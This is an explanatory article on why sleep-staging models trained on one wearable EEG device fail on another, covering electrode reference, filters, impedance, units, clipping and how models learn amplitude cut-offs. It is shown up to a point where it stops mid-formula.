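# Why a model trained on one wearable's physiological signals can fail on another's

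## What does a model receive from a wearable, and what changes with the device?

Automatic sleep staging software sorts a night's recording into wakefulness and the stages of sleep. Researchers increasingly run it on signals from wearables such as headbands, forehead patches, earpieces, watches and rings. Most of this software uses machine-learning models, which developers fit to nights that a human expert has already scored. Those nights come from one or a few devices, and the fitted model depends on the kind of numbers those devices output. Other people then run the model on different hardware, sometimes because they have no choice. *Nightly variations in sleep quality and next-day cognitive performance* fell short of its plan to record 30 older adults with a headband because the product lost its support mid-study.

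Coon and colleagues' *ezscore-f* is a free set of sleep-staging models for forehead recordings, trained on nights from the ZMax, a headband with gel electrodes. A laboratory might run one of these models on a night from the DCM, an open-source forehead patch that *StARS DCM* (Coon, Peranich and Milsap, 2025) presents as a base for sleep research. Both devices record from the forehead, but the ZMax measures each side against an electrode in the middle, while the DCM's user chooses the electrode board, the number of channels (4 to 16) and the reference. The same brain activity can therefore produce different numbers in the two recordings. One version of *ezscore-f* reads raw signal sizes, for live use, and another reads a rescaled signal. Its developers report that the models work well on other forehead devices, so a change of device does not necessarily make them fail.

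### How an expert scores a night

The expert's labels come from polysomnography (PSG), the standard clinical sleep recording. PSG usually includes electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage differences on the skin that arise from brain activity, along with eye movements, muscle tone under the chin, heart activity, airflow, breathing effort, blood oxygen and body position (Salfi, Corigliano and colleagues, 2026, *The Potential of Ensemble‐Based Automated Sleep Staging on Single‐Channel EEG Signal*). A trained scorer assigns one sleep stage to each 30-second epoch, following the manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). Scoring a single night takes one to two hours.

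*A Systematic Review of Sleep in Patients with Disorders of Consciousness* summarises the five stages. Wakefulness shows an alpha rhythm, a regular wave of roughly 8 to 14 cycles per second (Hz). N1, the lightest sleep, brings slower theta waves. N2 has spindles, which are short bursts at about 11 to 16 Hz, and K-complexes, which are single large deflections. Slow waves dominate N3, or deep sleep. REM sleep has rapid eye movements but no very distinctive EEG pattern, so scorers rely on the eye and chin channels to identify it.

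A headband has no separate channels for those. In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset can influence later dream content*, experimenters who visually scored sleep stages in ZMax recordings looked for eye movements in the forehead EEG and for the absence of large body movements on the headband's accelerometer. An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, including the effect of gravity, so its output reflects posture as well as movement.

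To grade a model, researchers compare its stages with the expert's. Plain percentage agreement flatters a model when one answer is common, so they usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and a model each label the 1,000 epochs of a night as N3 or not N3. The expert labels 200 epochs N3 and the model labels 150, including 120 of the expert's 200. They agree on those 120 and on the 770 that neither labels N3, so their agreement is 89%. Two scorers who labeled epochs N3 at random at these rates would agree on 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85, or 71%. Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.62. A model that never labeled an epoch N3 would still agree with the expert on 80% of the epochs, but its kappa would be zero.

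Experts do not agree perfectly with each other either. Salfi and colleagues put agreement between laboratories at a kappa of about 0.60 to 0.80. In *Wearanize+*, Sikder, Verkaar and colleagues (2025) ran the automatic scorer U-Sleep on 96 PSG nights and got a kappa of 0.769 against their human scorer. That is about what one would expect from a second human, though U-Sleep's developers built it for this kind of recording.

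### The 75-microvolt rule

Deep sleep (N3) is the only stage with an explicit minimum wave amplitude. *From macro to micro* reproduces the AASM definition of a slow wave, which requires a frequency of 0.5 to 2 Hz and a peak-to-peak amplitude above 75 microvolts (µV). According to *Is it time to revisit the scoring of slow wave (N3) sleep?*, a scorer marks an epoch as N3 only if these waves fill at least 20% of it, or six seconds.

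The definition also specifies the electrodes. Scorers measure the wave over the frontal region relative to the opposite ear or mastoid (the bone behind the ear), using F4–M1 or F3–M2. F stands for frontal, C for central, O for occipital (the back of the head), and M for mastoid. Odd numbers are on the left, even numbers are on the right, and z marks the midline. A recorded difference between two such sites is called a derivation. The AASM accepts some other derivations for scoring in general, but *From macro to micro* points out that the AASM sets no slow-wave criterion for them.

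So the 75 µV figure applies only to a particular pair of electrodes. It has no official meaning on the ZMax's F7–Fpz derivation, and people who work with the device adjust for this. Hypnodyne, which makes the ZMax, trains scorers to use its own criteria for forehead recordings. In *Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation of Slow Oscillations Using a Wireless EEG Headband*, Jongejan, van der Heijden and Talamini (2026) cut the amplitude thresholds of their slow-wave detector by 40% because frontal referencing gives smaller waves.

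The 75 µV rule can affect a model even if nobody programs it in. The training labels follow the rule, so the epochs labelled N3 are mostly those with large waves. A model that reads raw amplitudes can therefore learn its own cut-off, based on how large those waves are in the signal from the source device, the one that recorded the training nights.

### From skin to file

The signal starts at the electrode, and electrodes differ between devices. For the PSG in Wearanize+, experimenters cleaned the skin with an abrasive gel, filled gold cups with conductive paste and measured the impedance of each contact (its opposition to current, which is high when the contact is poor). Few people would do this at home every night. The ZMax uses a sticky hydrogel patch, and the Dreem headband uses dry silicone electrodes with soft protrusions that reach through hair. *At-home sleep monitoring using generic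 ear-EEG* (Tabar, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system whose electrodes are coated titanium discs 2.6 mm across. It also reports a noise spike every 200 milliseconds, which came from communication inside the amplifier and grew worse as electrode impedance rose. A model trained on recordings from another device would have had no examples of this spike in its training data.

An amplifier then enlarges the voltage difference between the measuring electrode and the reference. Any voltage the two sites share cancels out, so the choice of reference strongly affects the size of a wave and can even invert it. For example, Jongejan and colleagues report that the ZMax's polarity is the reverse of that in mastoid-referenced EEG.

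Filters remove frequencies outside a chosen band, either in the hardware or later in software. A digitiser samples the remaining signal at fixed intervals and rounds each sample to one of a limited number of levels. The ear-EEG system's 14 bits give 16,384 levels, and the DCM's 24 bits give about 16.8 million. One epoch of one channel becomes a list of 7,680 numbers at 256 samples per second, or 7,500 at 250. If software reads a 250 Hz file as 256 Hz, every rhythm appears 2.4% too fast, so a 12.5 Hz spindle appears at 12.8 Hz.

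The last step, converting the signal to the right units, is easy to get wrong. Files commonly store whole numbers along with a scale that converts them to microvolts. A program may skip this conversion. It may also return volts when the training data were in microvolts, which makes the values too small by a factor of a million. The trace can still look normal on a screen that adjusts its scale automatically.

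The model receives either these samples or features computed from them. Tabar and colleagues computed 84 features for each epoch. *Morning Appointment Time Rather Than Training Load Affects Sleep* (Chauvineau, Mathieu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scorer built into the Dreem 3 starts from the relative power in four frequency bands. Using relative power discards the overall size of the signal.

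### Four systems compared

*Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a review by Kosnacova, Horvath and colleagues (2026), found that devices vary considerably in electrode layout, signal quality and how well they have been validated against PSG. The table compares three wearables with a small PSG montage that Salfi and colleagues used in people's homes. Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse optically through the skin.

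| System | Sensor set | EEG derivations | Sampling rate | EEG filter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZMax headband | Two EEG channels, accelerometer, PPG | F7–Fpz, F8–Fpz | 256 Hz | 0.1–128 Hz | Salfi and colleagues; Sikder and colleagues |
| Dreem 2 headband | Five dry EEG electrodes, accelerometer, pulse oximeter | Fpz–F7, Fpz–F8, F8–F7, Fpz–O1, Fpz–O2, F7–O1, F8–O2 | 250 Hz | 0.4–35 Hz | *Nightly variations in sleep quality and next-day cognitive performance* |
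| Ear-EEG | Two recording electrodes in each ear | One ear-to-ear difference, chosen anew for each epoch | 250 Hz | 0.1–100 Hz, in software | Tabar and colleagues |
| PSG, home montage | Three EEG channels, two eye channels, chin muscle | F4–M1, C4–M1, O2–M1 | 256 Hz | 0.3–35 Hz | Salfi and colleagues |

None of the wearables records the derivations the AASM uses to define a slow wave. The sampling rates hardly differ, and software can convert between them.

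A device's name alone does not determine its row in the table, because descriptions of the same device can differ. For the Dreem 2, *Protocol of the Budapest sleep, experiences, and traits study* gives a default filter of 0.4–18 Hz and places the middle forehead electrode at Fp1 instead of Fpz. Perhaps the two descriptions reflect different versions or export settings. Either way, the filter difference matters because a cutoff at 18 Hz removes most of the beta band (15–30 Hz), one of the four bands that the later Dreem 3's scorer uses.

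A recording file can also omit data from a sensor that was on the body. The main PSG unit in Wearanize+ registers movement but stores only a combined movement trace, not the three raw accelerometer axes. The axes can't be recovered from that trace, so to align the two recordings, Sikder and colleagues had to reduce the ZMax's three axes to a similar trace. They took the length of the acceleration vector and measured how far it departed from 1, its value at rest.

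### Device shift, and what it is not

Device shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs caused by a change of recording device, with the physiology unchanged. Here x is the input from one epoch, y is its sleep stage, and p(x) is how often each input occurs. The source device and the target device, on which people later use the model, give different p(x) even when the same person wears both on the same night.

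Other things tend to change along with the hardware. Deep sleep declines with age, and the Wearanize+ volunteers were 18 to 39 years old, so moving a model trained on them to a new headband in a geriatric clinic changes both the physiology and the device. The mix of sleep stages can also change, even when the signals within each stage don't. N3 is concentrated in the first half of the night and REM in the second, so recordings cut short by a flat battery contain too much N3 and too little REM. A new human scorer doesn't change the model's input or output, but if the new scorer is stricter about N3, the model's kappa can fall.

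Recording both devices at once separates the effects of the device from differences between sleepers, nights and scorers. Salfi and colleagues recorded 10 people wearing a ZMax and a PSG system together, which produced 35 usable nights. The sleeper, night and expert labels are the same for both signals, so the remaining differences are in hardware, electrode placement and skin contact. A comparison of two devices' published kappas, from different volunteers and different scorers, can't separate these effects.

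The standard machine-learning textbook treatment of changed inputs, called covariate shift, assumes that p(x) changes while p(y | x), the probability of each sleep stage given the input, stays the same. Device shift often breaks that assumption. Suppose the source device records F4–M1 and the target device records every wave at half the size. A 50 µV slow wave in a source file is too small to count towards N3. A 50 µV wave in a target file would have measured 100 µV on the source device, which is large enough to count. The correct stage for the same input can therefore depend on the device. In this example no information is lost, so anyone who knows about the halving can undo it by doubling the signal.

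A changed reference is worse because the subtraction cannot always be undone. F7–Fpz equals F7–M1 minus Fpz–M1, so a PSG system with all three electrodes can reproduce the headband's derivation, and Jongejan and colleagues re-referenced their PSG to Fpz to do this. The headband's signal cannot be converted to F7–M1, because the headband has no mastoid electrode and the subtraction removes the part of the slow wave that F7 and Fpz share.

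Some evidence suggests that the ZMax's forehead electrode arrangement loses information about sleep stage, as well as producing a signal unfamiliar to the model. Parry and Briganti (2026), in *Signal Quality Screening and Automated Sleep Stage Agreement in Home EEG*, ran two automatic scorers on ZMax nights and found that both confused N2 with N3, in opposite directions. Signal quality did not predict the scorers' performance among technically adequate recordings, so Parry and Briganti conclude by elimination that the electrode arrangement is the main limit. Salfi and colleagues tested the arrangement more directly by moving the ZMax's reference to the mastoid. Scorers trained on PSG then agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.84, but the study did not run the standard forehead reference on the same nights, so this figure does not show how much the change helped.

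The evidence on lost sensors is more quantitative. *How Far Can Wearable-Compatible Signals Go?* (2026) trained the same compact model separately on different sensor sets, using the same method each time. The model's kappa was 0.255 with a consumer watch's heart rate and movement data, and 0.796 with EEG and eye signals. The study attributes about 0.24 of that gap to the watch's signals being poorer than laboratory recordings without EEG, and about 0.30 to the absence of EEG. The watch result comes from 31 people, so the sample may explain some of the gap. The watch version scored 0.255 even after training on watch data, so these results don't show how an unadapted model would perform on a new device.

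## How do the reference electrode, amplifier and filters change the recorded signal?

Between the skin and the file, every EEG device performs the same few operations with different settings:

recorded signal = round and clip [gain × filter(A − B) + noise]

A is the electrical potential at the measuring electrode, and B is the potential at the reference. The filter weakens some frequencies more than others, the gain multiplies the result by a constant, and the skin contact and electronics add noise. The digitiser then rounds each value and clips any that fall outside its range. This is a simplification, because real noise enters at every stage, including before the gain, but it is good enough to identify which differences between two devices software can undo.

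Differences in gain are the easiest to correct. In *Comparison analysis between standard polysomnographic data and in-ear-EEG signals*, Palo, Fiorillo and colleagues (2024) recorded polysomnography (PSG) and in-ear EEG simultaneously in 10 people. They multiplied the ear signal by the ratio of the two signals' standard deviations, which brought it into the PSG's amplitude range. Dividing by the same number restores the original. The multiplication also enlarges the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

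### The reference

No electrode on the body sits at zero volts. *Normative Structure of Resting-State EEG in Bipolar Derivations for Daily Clinical Practice* points out that a true zero reference would have to be infinitely far away. The mastoid is a compromise, and it has activity of its own. *Sources of Variation in the Spectral Slope of the Sleep EEG* examined the difference between the two mastoids, which was expected to show few signs of cortical arousal. That signal closely followed muscle activity and often separated the sleep states better than C3–C4 did. Averaging the two mastoids into one reference greatly reduced the signs of contamination from muscle and heart.

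To see how changing the reference affects a slow wave, suppose that at the wave's peak F7 is at −100 µV, Fpz at −85 µV and the mastoid at −10 µV.

- F7 minus mastoid: −100 − (−10) = −90 µV
- F7 minus Fpz: −100 − (−85) = −15 µV

With 5 µV of noise in each recording, the signal-to-noise ratio is 18 in the first and 3 in the second. Multiplying the second recording by six makes its wave −90 µV too, but it also raises the noise to 30 µV, so the ratio is still 3.

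Real losses are smaller than in this example. Jongejan and colleagues report that the ZMax's amplitude is about 40% lower than that of conventionally referenced EEG, which would reduce the ratio from 18 to about 11 if the noise stayed the same. The example also has the wrong sign for the ZMax, which records slow waves inverted. This would happen if Fpz went further negative than F7. Swapping their potentials in the example would make the difference +15 µV.

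*Assessment of Human Sleep Depth Is Being De-Standardized* (Kemp, van Someren and colleagues, 2013) measured this effect in patients with sleep disorders. The study recorded eight electrodes at once, each against the same reference (Pz), and built six derivations by subtraction. Software then averaged the size of the 0.5–2 Hz activity over five-minute periods of N3 in 29 patients. In the first period, the mean was 22.5 µV on F4–M1, 18.4 µV on C4–M1 and 13.6 µV on Fpz–E1, where E1 is an electrode beside the left eye. These averages are much smaller than the peak-to-peak heights in the 75 µV rule, but proportional to them. Because the patients, times and amplifier were the same for all three derivations, the differences came only from which electrodes were subtracted.

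Kemp and colleagues suggest keeping the 75 µV threshold for C4–M1 and using 90 µV for F4–M1, 57 µV for Fz–Cz and 56 µV for Fpz–E1. These thresholds correct for the average difference between derivations, but no single factor converts one derivation's amplitude into another's for every sleeper. Even after the researchers divided out everything that affected all six derivations equally, such as age and depth of sleep, the patient with the largest Fpz–E1 waves had about twice the amplitude of the patient with the smallest.

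The ZMax's reference probably explains most of why its signal is small, though not quite all. When Salfi and colleagues moved the reference to the mastoid, slow waves averaged 200 µV peak to peak, against 205 µV on the PSG, which mostly rules out the amplifier as the cause. However, their detector ignored waves under 140 µV, which brings the two averages closer together. Spindles, which had no fixed minimum, averaged 59 µV on the ZMax and 70 µV on the PSG. Salfi and colleagues attribute that gap to the headband's electrode sitting further forward. Jongejan and colleagues compared the ordinary ZMax with a PSG signal that they had re-referenced to Fpz. By eye, the headband's trace was still smaller and had more sweat and eye-movement artefacts.

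Electrodes that are closer together pick up more of the same signal, so subtracting one from the other cancels more of it. *Ear-EEG sensitivity modeling for neural sources and ocular artifacts* counted how many simulated brain sources each channel could detect. Channels within one ear reached 0.3 of the scalp EEG average, while channels from ear to ear reached 0.9.

The Dreem 2, for example, records both short and long electrode pairs. In the *Protocol of the Budapest sleep, experiences, and traits study*, pairs within the forehead had lower voltages than pairs running from front to back. The closest pair, Fp1–F7, largely lacked the spindle peak that the other channels had. Slow-wave power declines with age, so its correlation with age gives a rough idea of how much of the slow-wave signal each channel retains. The correlation was −0.46 on the two front-to-back channels and −0.12 on Fp1–F7.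 However, under the strictest quality rule, 1,160 nights were usable on F8–F7 and only 691 on the longer F8–O2, because the electrodes at the back of the head made poorer contact.

A missing spindle peak alongside surviving slow waves also means that a new reference changes the shape of the spectrum. *Distance of bipolar re-referencing imparts nonlinear frequency-specific influences* (Caldwell, Krish and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of effect in recordings from inside the skull, where the distance between paired electrodes affected some frequencies more than others. Those electrodes sit far closer together than a headband's, so the numbers don't apply to headbands. But a change of reference still can't be treated as a change of gain, which would scale all frequencies equally.

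Whether software can rebuild a derivation depends on which channels the file contains. The National Sleep Research Resource's *montage and sampling rate information* lists a clinical dataset that stores F3, F4, C3 and C4 each against Fpz. Subtracting the C3 channel from the F3 channel gives F3–C3 exactly, because Fpz cancels. The archive's *montage and sampling rate information shhs2* describes another dataset with C3–A2 and C4–A1, where A1 and A2 are the two ears. Those two channels alone aren't enough to compute C3–C4, because their different references don't cancel.

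### The lower filter limit

A high-pass filter removes slow drift, such as the drift that sweat causes, and in doing so weakens slow waves a little above its cutoff. For the simplest kind, a first-order filter, the fraction of a wave's amplitude that passes is

f / √(f² + c²)

where f is the wave's frequency and c is the cutoff. For a slow wave at 0.8 Hz, a cutoff of 0.1 Hz passes 0.8 / √(0.64 + 0.01), or about 99%. A cutoff of 0.4 Hz passes 0.8 / √(0.64 + 0.16), or about 89%. These are the lower limits of the ZMax and the Dreem. An 80 µV wave would come out at 79 µV with the first and 72 µV with the second, which puts it on opposite sides of the 75 µV line. A filter that works on the signal as it arrives also moves the wave's peaks earlier, by about 25 milliseconds in the first case and 92 in the second.

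The loss depends on the filter's steepness as well as its cutoff. Wearipedia's *Guide to Extracting Data w/ APIs from the Dreem Headband* describes the Dreem's filter as a second-order Butterworth, a common design with a flat response over the frequencies it keeps. If each edge is second-order, the 0.4 Hz limit passes about 97% of the same 0.8 Hz wave. Some descriptions give a time constant instead of a cutoff. The University of Zurich's *Filter characteristics* gives one second for its sleep laboratory's amplifier, which corresponds to a cutoff of 1 / (2π × 1), or 0.16 Hz.

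Software can partly reverse a known filter by dividing each frequency component by the fraction that the filter passed. This works well near the cutoff, where dividing by 0.89 restores the slow wave, but poorly far below it. At 0.04 Hz, the first-order filter with a 0.4 Hz cutoff passes only 10%, so restoring that component means multiplying it by ten, along with the noise and rounding error that entered after the filter.

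### 18 Hz or 35 Hz

Other papers on the headband also differ over whether the Dreem 2's upper limit is 18 or 35 Hz. *Caffeine Intake Alters Recovery Sleep after Sleep Deprivation* and a review by Mohamed, Mohamed and Kim (2023), *Advancements in Wearable EEG Technology for Improved Home-Based Sleep Monitoring and Assessment*, give 18 Hz. Chauvineau and colleagues report 35 Hz for the Dreem 3.

The table shows how much amplitude each limit would pass if both filters had second-order Butterworth edges. This is an assumption, because the studies that give 18 Hz as the headband's limit don't state the filter's order.

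| Frequency | Passed with an 18 Hz limit | Passed with a 35 Hz limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 Hz (spindle) | 90% | 99% |
| 16 Hz (top of the spindle range) | 78% | 98% |
| 25 Hz (beta) | 46% | 89% |
| 30 Hz (top of the beta band) | 34% | 81% |

Both settings preserve spindles, though the 18 Hz limit weakens the faster ones. Beta activity loses much more. At 25 Hz, the lower limit leaves 21% of the power and the higher one leaves 79%. The lower limit also weakens much of the muscle activity that reaches the forehead electrodes, because it lies in the same range. A steeper filter would leave so little signal above 18 Hz that no inverse filter could recover it.

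A narrow filter can also make a recording look cleaner than it is. In *A Protocol for Comparing Dry and Wet EEG Electrodes During Sleep*, Leach, Chung and colleagues (2020) calculated signal quality as slow-wave power divided by the power between 20 and 40 Hz, which they treated as noise. A steep low-pass filter at 18 Hz would remove nearly all the power in that higher band, so the ratio would rise sharply even if the signal at the electrode were no better.

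The frequencies lost to filtering may depend on whether the raw or filtered recording was saved. Wearipedia found both raw and filtered EEG among the Dreem's downloadable data, so a laboratory with the raw version can choose its own filter limits. Researchers also filter recordings afterwards. *NAPS* (2025), which evaluates sleep-staging models on recordings from outside their training data, describes one collection, the Dreem Open Datasets, filtered at 0.4–18 Hz and another filtered at 0.3–70 Hz.

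### Skin contact and input impedance

The skin contact and the amplifier's input share the voltage between them in proportion to their impedances. The fraction that reaches the amplifier is

input impedance / (input impedance + contact impedance)

Dry electrodes have higher contact impedance than gelled ones, but with a modern amplifier this hardly weakens the signal. *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset can influence later dream content* reports an input impedance of 0.8 to 2.0 gigaohms for the ZMax, and Palo and colleagues accepted dry ear contacts up to 300 kilohms. At those values, less than 0.04% of the signal would be lost. With an input impedance of 1 megaohm, a 300-kilohm contact would lose 23%.

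A mismatch in impedance between the two contacts does more harm. The body picks up mains voltage, which reaches both electrodes and should cancel in the subtraction. If one contact has a higher impedance, slightly less of that voltage reaches the amplifier from that side, and the difference stays in the signal. Suppose the body carries 10,000 µV of mains hum (an invented figure) and one contact's impedance is 300 kilohms higher than the other's. Even with an amplifier input impedance of 0.8 gigaohms, about 4 µV of hum remains, a quarter of the 15 µV slow wave in the reference example. A filter can remove the hum, but it also removes any brain activity at the same frequency.

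Sweat artefacts are harder to remove. Leach and colleagues put a dry electrode on one side of the forehead and a gelled one on the other in four sleepers. Each had a reference of its own type behind the opposite ear, and the two sets used identical 24-bit amplifiers. The signal-to-noise ratios were almost equal, at 23.3 and 23.5 decibels, but they were calculated only from N2 and N3 epochs that were clean on every channel. A scorer marked 967 four-second windows with large, slow, wave-like artefacts on the dry channel and 9 on the gelled one. Leach and colleagues suspect that sweat glands caused them. The artefacts have about the same height and duration as real slow waves, so a filter that removed them would remove the slow waves too. The study had only four participants, with large differences between them, so it can't show how often this happens in general.

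### Range, resolution and sampling rate

A digitiser covers a limited range of voltages. Emotiv's *Technical Specifications* gives a total range of 8,400 µV for a five-channel headset, far more than any slow wave spans. The extra range leaves room for movement and for the steady voltage that builds up where the electrode meets the skin. Emotiv blocks that steady voltage before digitising (AC coupling). Bitbrain lists a sleep headband that records from DC (zero frequency) up to 40 Hz, so its range has to accommodate the steady voltage as well as the EEG. When the total exceeds the range, the recorded peaks are flattened and their true height is lost.

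Software can also clip the signal, and at much lower levels. *OSF* (2026), which describes a sleep model trained on about 20 million epochs, rescales each channel by its standard deviation over the night and then clips it at six standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 20 µV, the limit would be 120 µV. Salfi and colleagues detected slow waves with negative peaks averaging about 133 µV, so this limit would flatten many of them. On a noisier night, a larger standard deviation would raise the limit and the same waves would pass intact.

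Resolution matters less than advertised bit counts suggest. Emotiv's 14 bits give steps of 0.51 µV, so rounding changes a value by at most about a quarter of a microvolt. The Muse 2 headband has 12 bits, according to the Tecnológico de Monterrey's *Muse 2 Headband Specifications (Neuronal Tracking)*. Its step size also depends on its voltage range, which the bit count alone doesn't give. Over Emotiv's range, 12 bits would give steps of about 2 µV, and a smaller range would give finer steps. Rounding becomes a problem only when the wave is small. For example, a 15 µV wave recorded in 2 µV steps spans only seven or eight levels.

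A recording can only represent frequencies below half its sampling rate. *OSF* resamples every channel to 64 Hz, which leaves nothing above 32 Hz, and resampling to a higher rate later would not restore what was lost. Before the rate is reduced, a low-pass filter must remove frequencies above the new limit. Otherwise they appear as false lower frequencies, an effect called aliasing. For example, 50 Hz mains hum sampled at 64 Hz without this filter appears as a 14 Hz rhythm, in the middle of the spindle range. To prevent aliasing, the University of Zurich laboratory applied a 49 Hz low-pass filter before reducing the sampling rate from 512 to 128 Hz.

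Mains filters vary in width and in the frequencies they block. Zurich's 50 Hz filter cut amplitude to 71% at 41 and 59 Hz, while Kemp and colleagues used one only 1 Hz wide. Emotiv blocks both 50 and 60 Hz. These filters all act above the main sleep rhythms, so they do little damage to slow waves or spindles. A mismatch appears when the source device filters out mains hum and the target device, such as the ZMax, records it within its 0.1–128 Hz band. The hum can be removed afterwards, so a recording band that is too wide is a smaller problem than one that is too narrow.

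### Units

Using the wrong unit changes the numbers more than any hardware difference does. A 90 µV wave is 90 in microvolts, 0.09 in millivolts and 0.00009 in volts. Some researchers also rescale the signals. *NAPS* describes dividing the Dreem Open Datasets' signals by 500, which turns the same wave into 0.18. A model that takes raw amplitudes as input will receive four different values for the same wave.

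Multiplying by the right factor fixes a unit error, provided no earlier step has clipped or rounded the data. If a program expects microvolts and clips at ±500, but the file is in nanovolts, a 90 µV wave is read as 90,000 and clipped to 500, as is nearly every other wave in the night. Rounding can also erase the signal. A file in volts saved to three decimal places contains only zeros, because 90 µV is 0.00009 V.

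| Change | Effect on the signal | Can software reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different gain or units | Multiplies every value by a constant | Yes, if the factor is known and no clipping or coarse rounding followed |
| Different reference | Cancels what the two sites share; alters size, sometimes sign, and spectrum | Only if the file holds the channels needed for the subtraction |
| Higher lower limit (0.4 instead of 0.1 Hz) | Weakens slow waves and can shift them in time | Largely, near the cutoff and with a known filter; not far below it |
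| Lower upper limit (18 instead of 35 Hz) | Removes much of the beta and muscle activity | Partly, near the cutoff; not where noise or rounding exceeds what is left |
| Mains filter | Removes a band around 50 or 60 Hz | Not at the centre of the band |
| High contact impedance | Weakens the signal, usually very slightly | Yes, if both impedances are known |
| Mismatched contacts | Let mains hum into the signal | A filter removes the hum and any EEG at that frequency |
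| Sweat on dry electrodes | Adds waves that resemble slow waves | No; discarding the affected stretches is the usual resort |
| Clipping | Flattens large waves | No |
| Coarser resolution | Adds a rounding error of up to half a step | No, but the error is usually small |
| Lower sampling rate | Removes everything above half the new rate; aliasing if no filter comes first | No |

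## How does a model come to depend on the amplitudes it was trained on?

Training adjusts a sleep-staging model's weights, the internal numbers that turn a signal into a stage, so that its answers match the expert's labels as closely as possible. The mismatch is usually measured by cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct stage. A probability of 0.92 gives a loss of 0.08, while a probability of 0.18 gives a loss of 1.7. Training lowers the average loss over all the epochs, and the model can come to rely on any pattern in the data that helps lower it, including the absolute size of the slow waves.

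### Why training favours amplitude

Labels that follow the 75 µV rule make amplitude a good cue for deep sleep. *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026) explains that the older Rechtschaffen and Kales rules split deep sleep into stages S3 and S4, according to how much of the epoch contained slow waves. The AASM later merged these stages into N3. Because the older labels also depend on slow waves, a model trained on them can learn much the same cue.

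Models for wearables also have fewer cues besides amplitude. *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* stages sleep from a single derivation, Fpz–Cz, with no chin channel. Fpz–Cz picks up the alpha rhythm of wakefulness only weakly and shows eye movements only as artefacts. With so few other cues, a model probably gains more from amplitude than it would with full polysomnography.

A model could separate N2 from N3 without absolute amplitude, for example by dividing slow-wave power by beta power, which would cancel out a change of gain. But if the ratio and the raw amplitude work equally well on the source device, they give the same training loss, so training does not steer the model towards the ratio. If the raw amplitude works slightly better, training will favour it.

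Sleepers differ in amplitude, which discourages the model from using a very sharp cut-off. However, their amplitudes vary around the source device's average, and the training data contain no nights on which every wave of every sleeper is 40% smaller.

The usual test doesn't reveal the problem either. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) evaluates a sleep model on three wearable datasets and divides each by participant, so that nobody's nights appear in both training and test. This is good practice, because it prevents a model from scoring well by memorising individuals. But the held-out people wore the same kind of device as the rest, so the test can't show how a model would handle another one. (SleepFM-2 itself rescales each channel over the recording, which removes a constant gain.)

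Bomatter and Gouk (2025), in *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, trained three kinds of network on three tasks, including five-stage sleep staging. In some runs they multiplied each EEG channel by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, so signal size could vary fourfold and a fixed cut-off in microvolts would be of little use. Accuracy changed little and in no consistent direction, so the networks could apparently stage sleep about as well from other cues. However, this accuracy is an average over all five stages, and accuracy on N3 alone might have fallen more.

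The random factors also brought no consistent benefit. This isn't surprising if the test and training recordings come from the same dataset, because tolerance to differences in gain wouldn't improve the scores there. A developer who judged the method by these scores alone would have little reason to adopt it, even if it would help on another device.

### A worked example: N3 or N2?

Suppose that on the source device the slow waves in N2 epochs average 55 µV and those in N3 epochs average 95 µV. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 µV, and the two stages are equally common. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to calculate what a well-trained model would learn. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the logarithm of the odds of N3 over N2 is a straight line:

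score = (95 − 55) / 20² × (amplitude − 75) = 0.1 × amplitude − 7.5

The line crosses zero at 75 µV, halfway between the two averages. To turn the score into a probability of N3, the model applies the logistic function:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A 100 µV wave scores 0.1 × 100 − 7.5 = 2.5, which gives an N3 probability of 0.92. Suppose the same person then wears a target device that records every wave at 0.6 times the size, about the reduction Jongejan and colleagues reported for the ZMax compared with conventionally referenced EEG. The device records the 100 µV wave as 60 µV, which scores −1.5, so the N3 probability falls to 0.18 and the model classifies the wave as N2 with a probability of 0.82.

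| Wave on the source device | Probability of N3 | Same wave at a gain of 0.6 | Probability of N3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µV | 0.08 | 30 µV | 0.01 |
| 75 µV | 0.50 | 45 µV | 0.05 |
| 100 µV | 0.92 | 60 µV | 0.18 |
| 125 µV | 0.99 | 75 µV | 0.50 |
| 150 µV | above 0.99 | 90 µV | 0.82 |

Neither the input nor the model's output looks wrong. A 60 µV wave is ordinary on the source device, where it usually indicates N2, so a check for unusual inputs would not flag it. The probability of 0.82 is also high enough to look like a confident, routine decision.

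On the source device, the 75 µV cut-off lies one standard deviation from each stage's average, so over a whole night the model would classify 84% of the epochs in each stage correctly. At a gain of 0.6, N3 epochs average 57 µV with a standard deviation of 12 µV, so only 7% of them exceed 75 µV. Nearly all N2 epochs are still classified correctly, so accuracy over the two stages is 53%, barely better than guessing. The model fails only because its cut-off is in the wrong place. The target device has lost no information here, and a cut-off of 45 µV would bring both stages back to 84%.

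A device with a larger signal causes the opposite error. If the gain is 1.67 (the inverse of 0.6), N2 epochs average 92 µV, and the model labels 69% of them N3. The sleeper would appear to have had far more deep sleep than they did.

### Decision trees and power features

Few models use a cut-off as simple as this one, but many use the same kind. A decision tree sorts each epoch by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether its slow-wave power exceeds a certain value. Training sets these values, called split thresholds, to separate the stages in the source recordings. When the signal shrinks, an epoch just above a threshold can fall below it and move to the other branch, and the rest of that branch then determines its stage.

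Some features magnify a change in gain. Suppose slow waves of 80 to 120 µV fill nine seconds of an epoch, more than the six seconds that N3 requires. At a gain of 0.6, they measure 48 to 72 µV. A feature that counts the seconds with waves above 75 µV therefore drops from nine to zero, although their measured amplitude fell by only 40%.

More often, the features measure power in a frequency band on a logarithmic scale. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a gain of g changes it by

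10 × log₁₀(g²) = 20 × log₁₀(g) decibels

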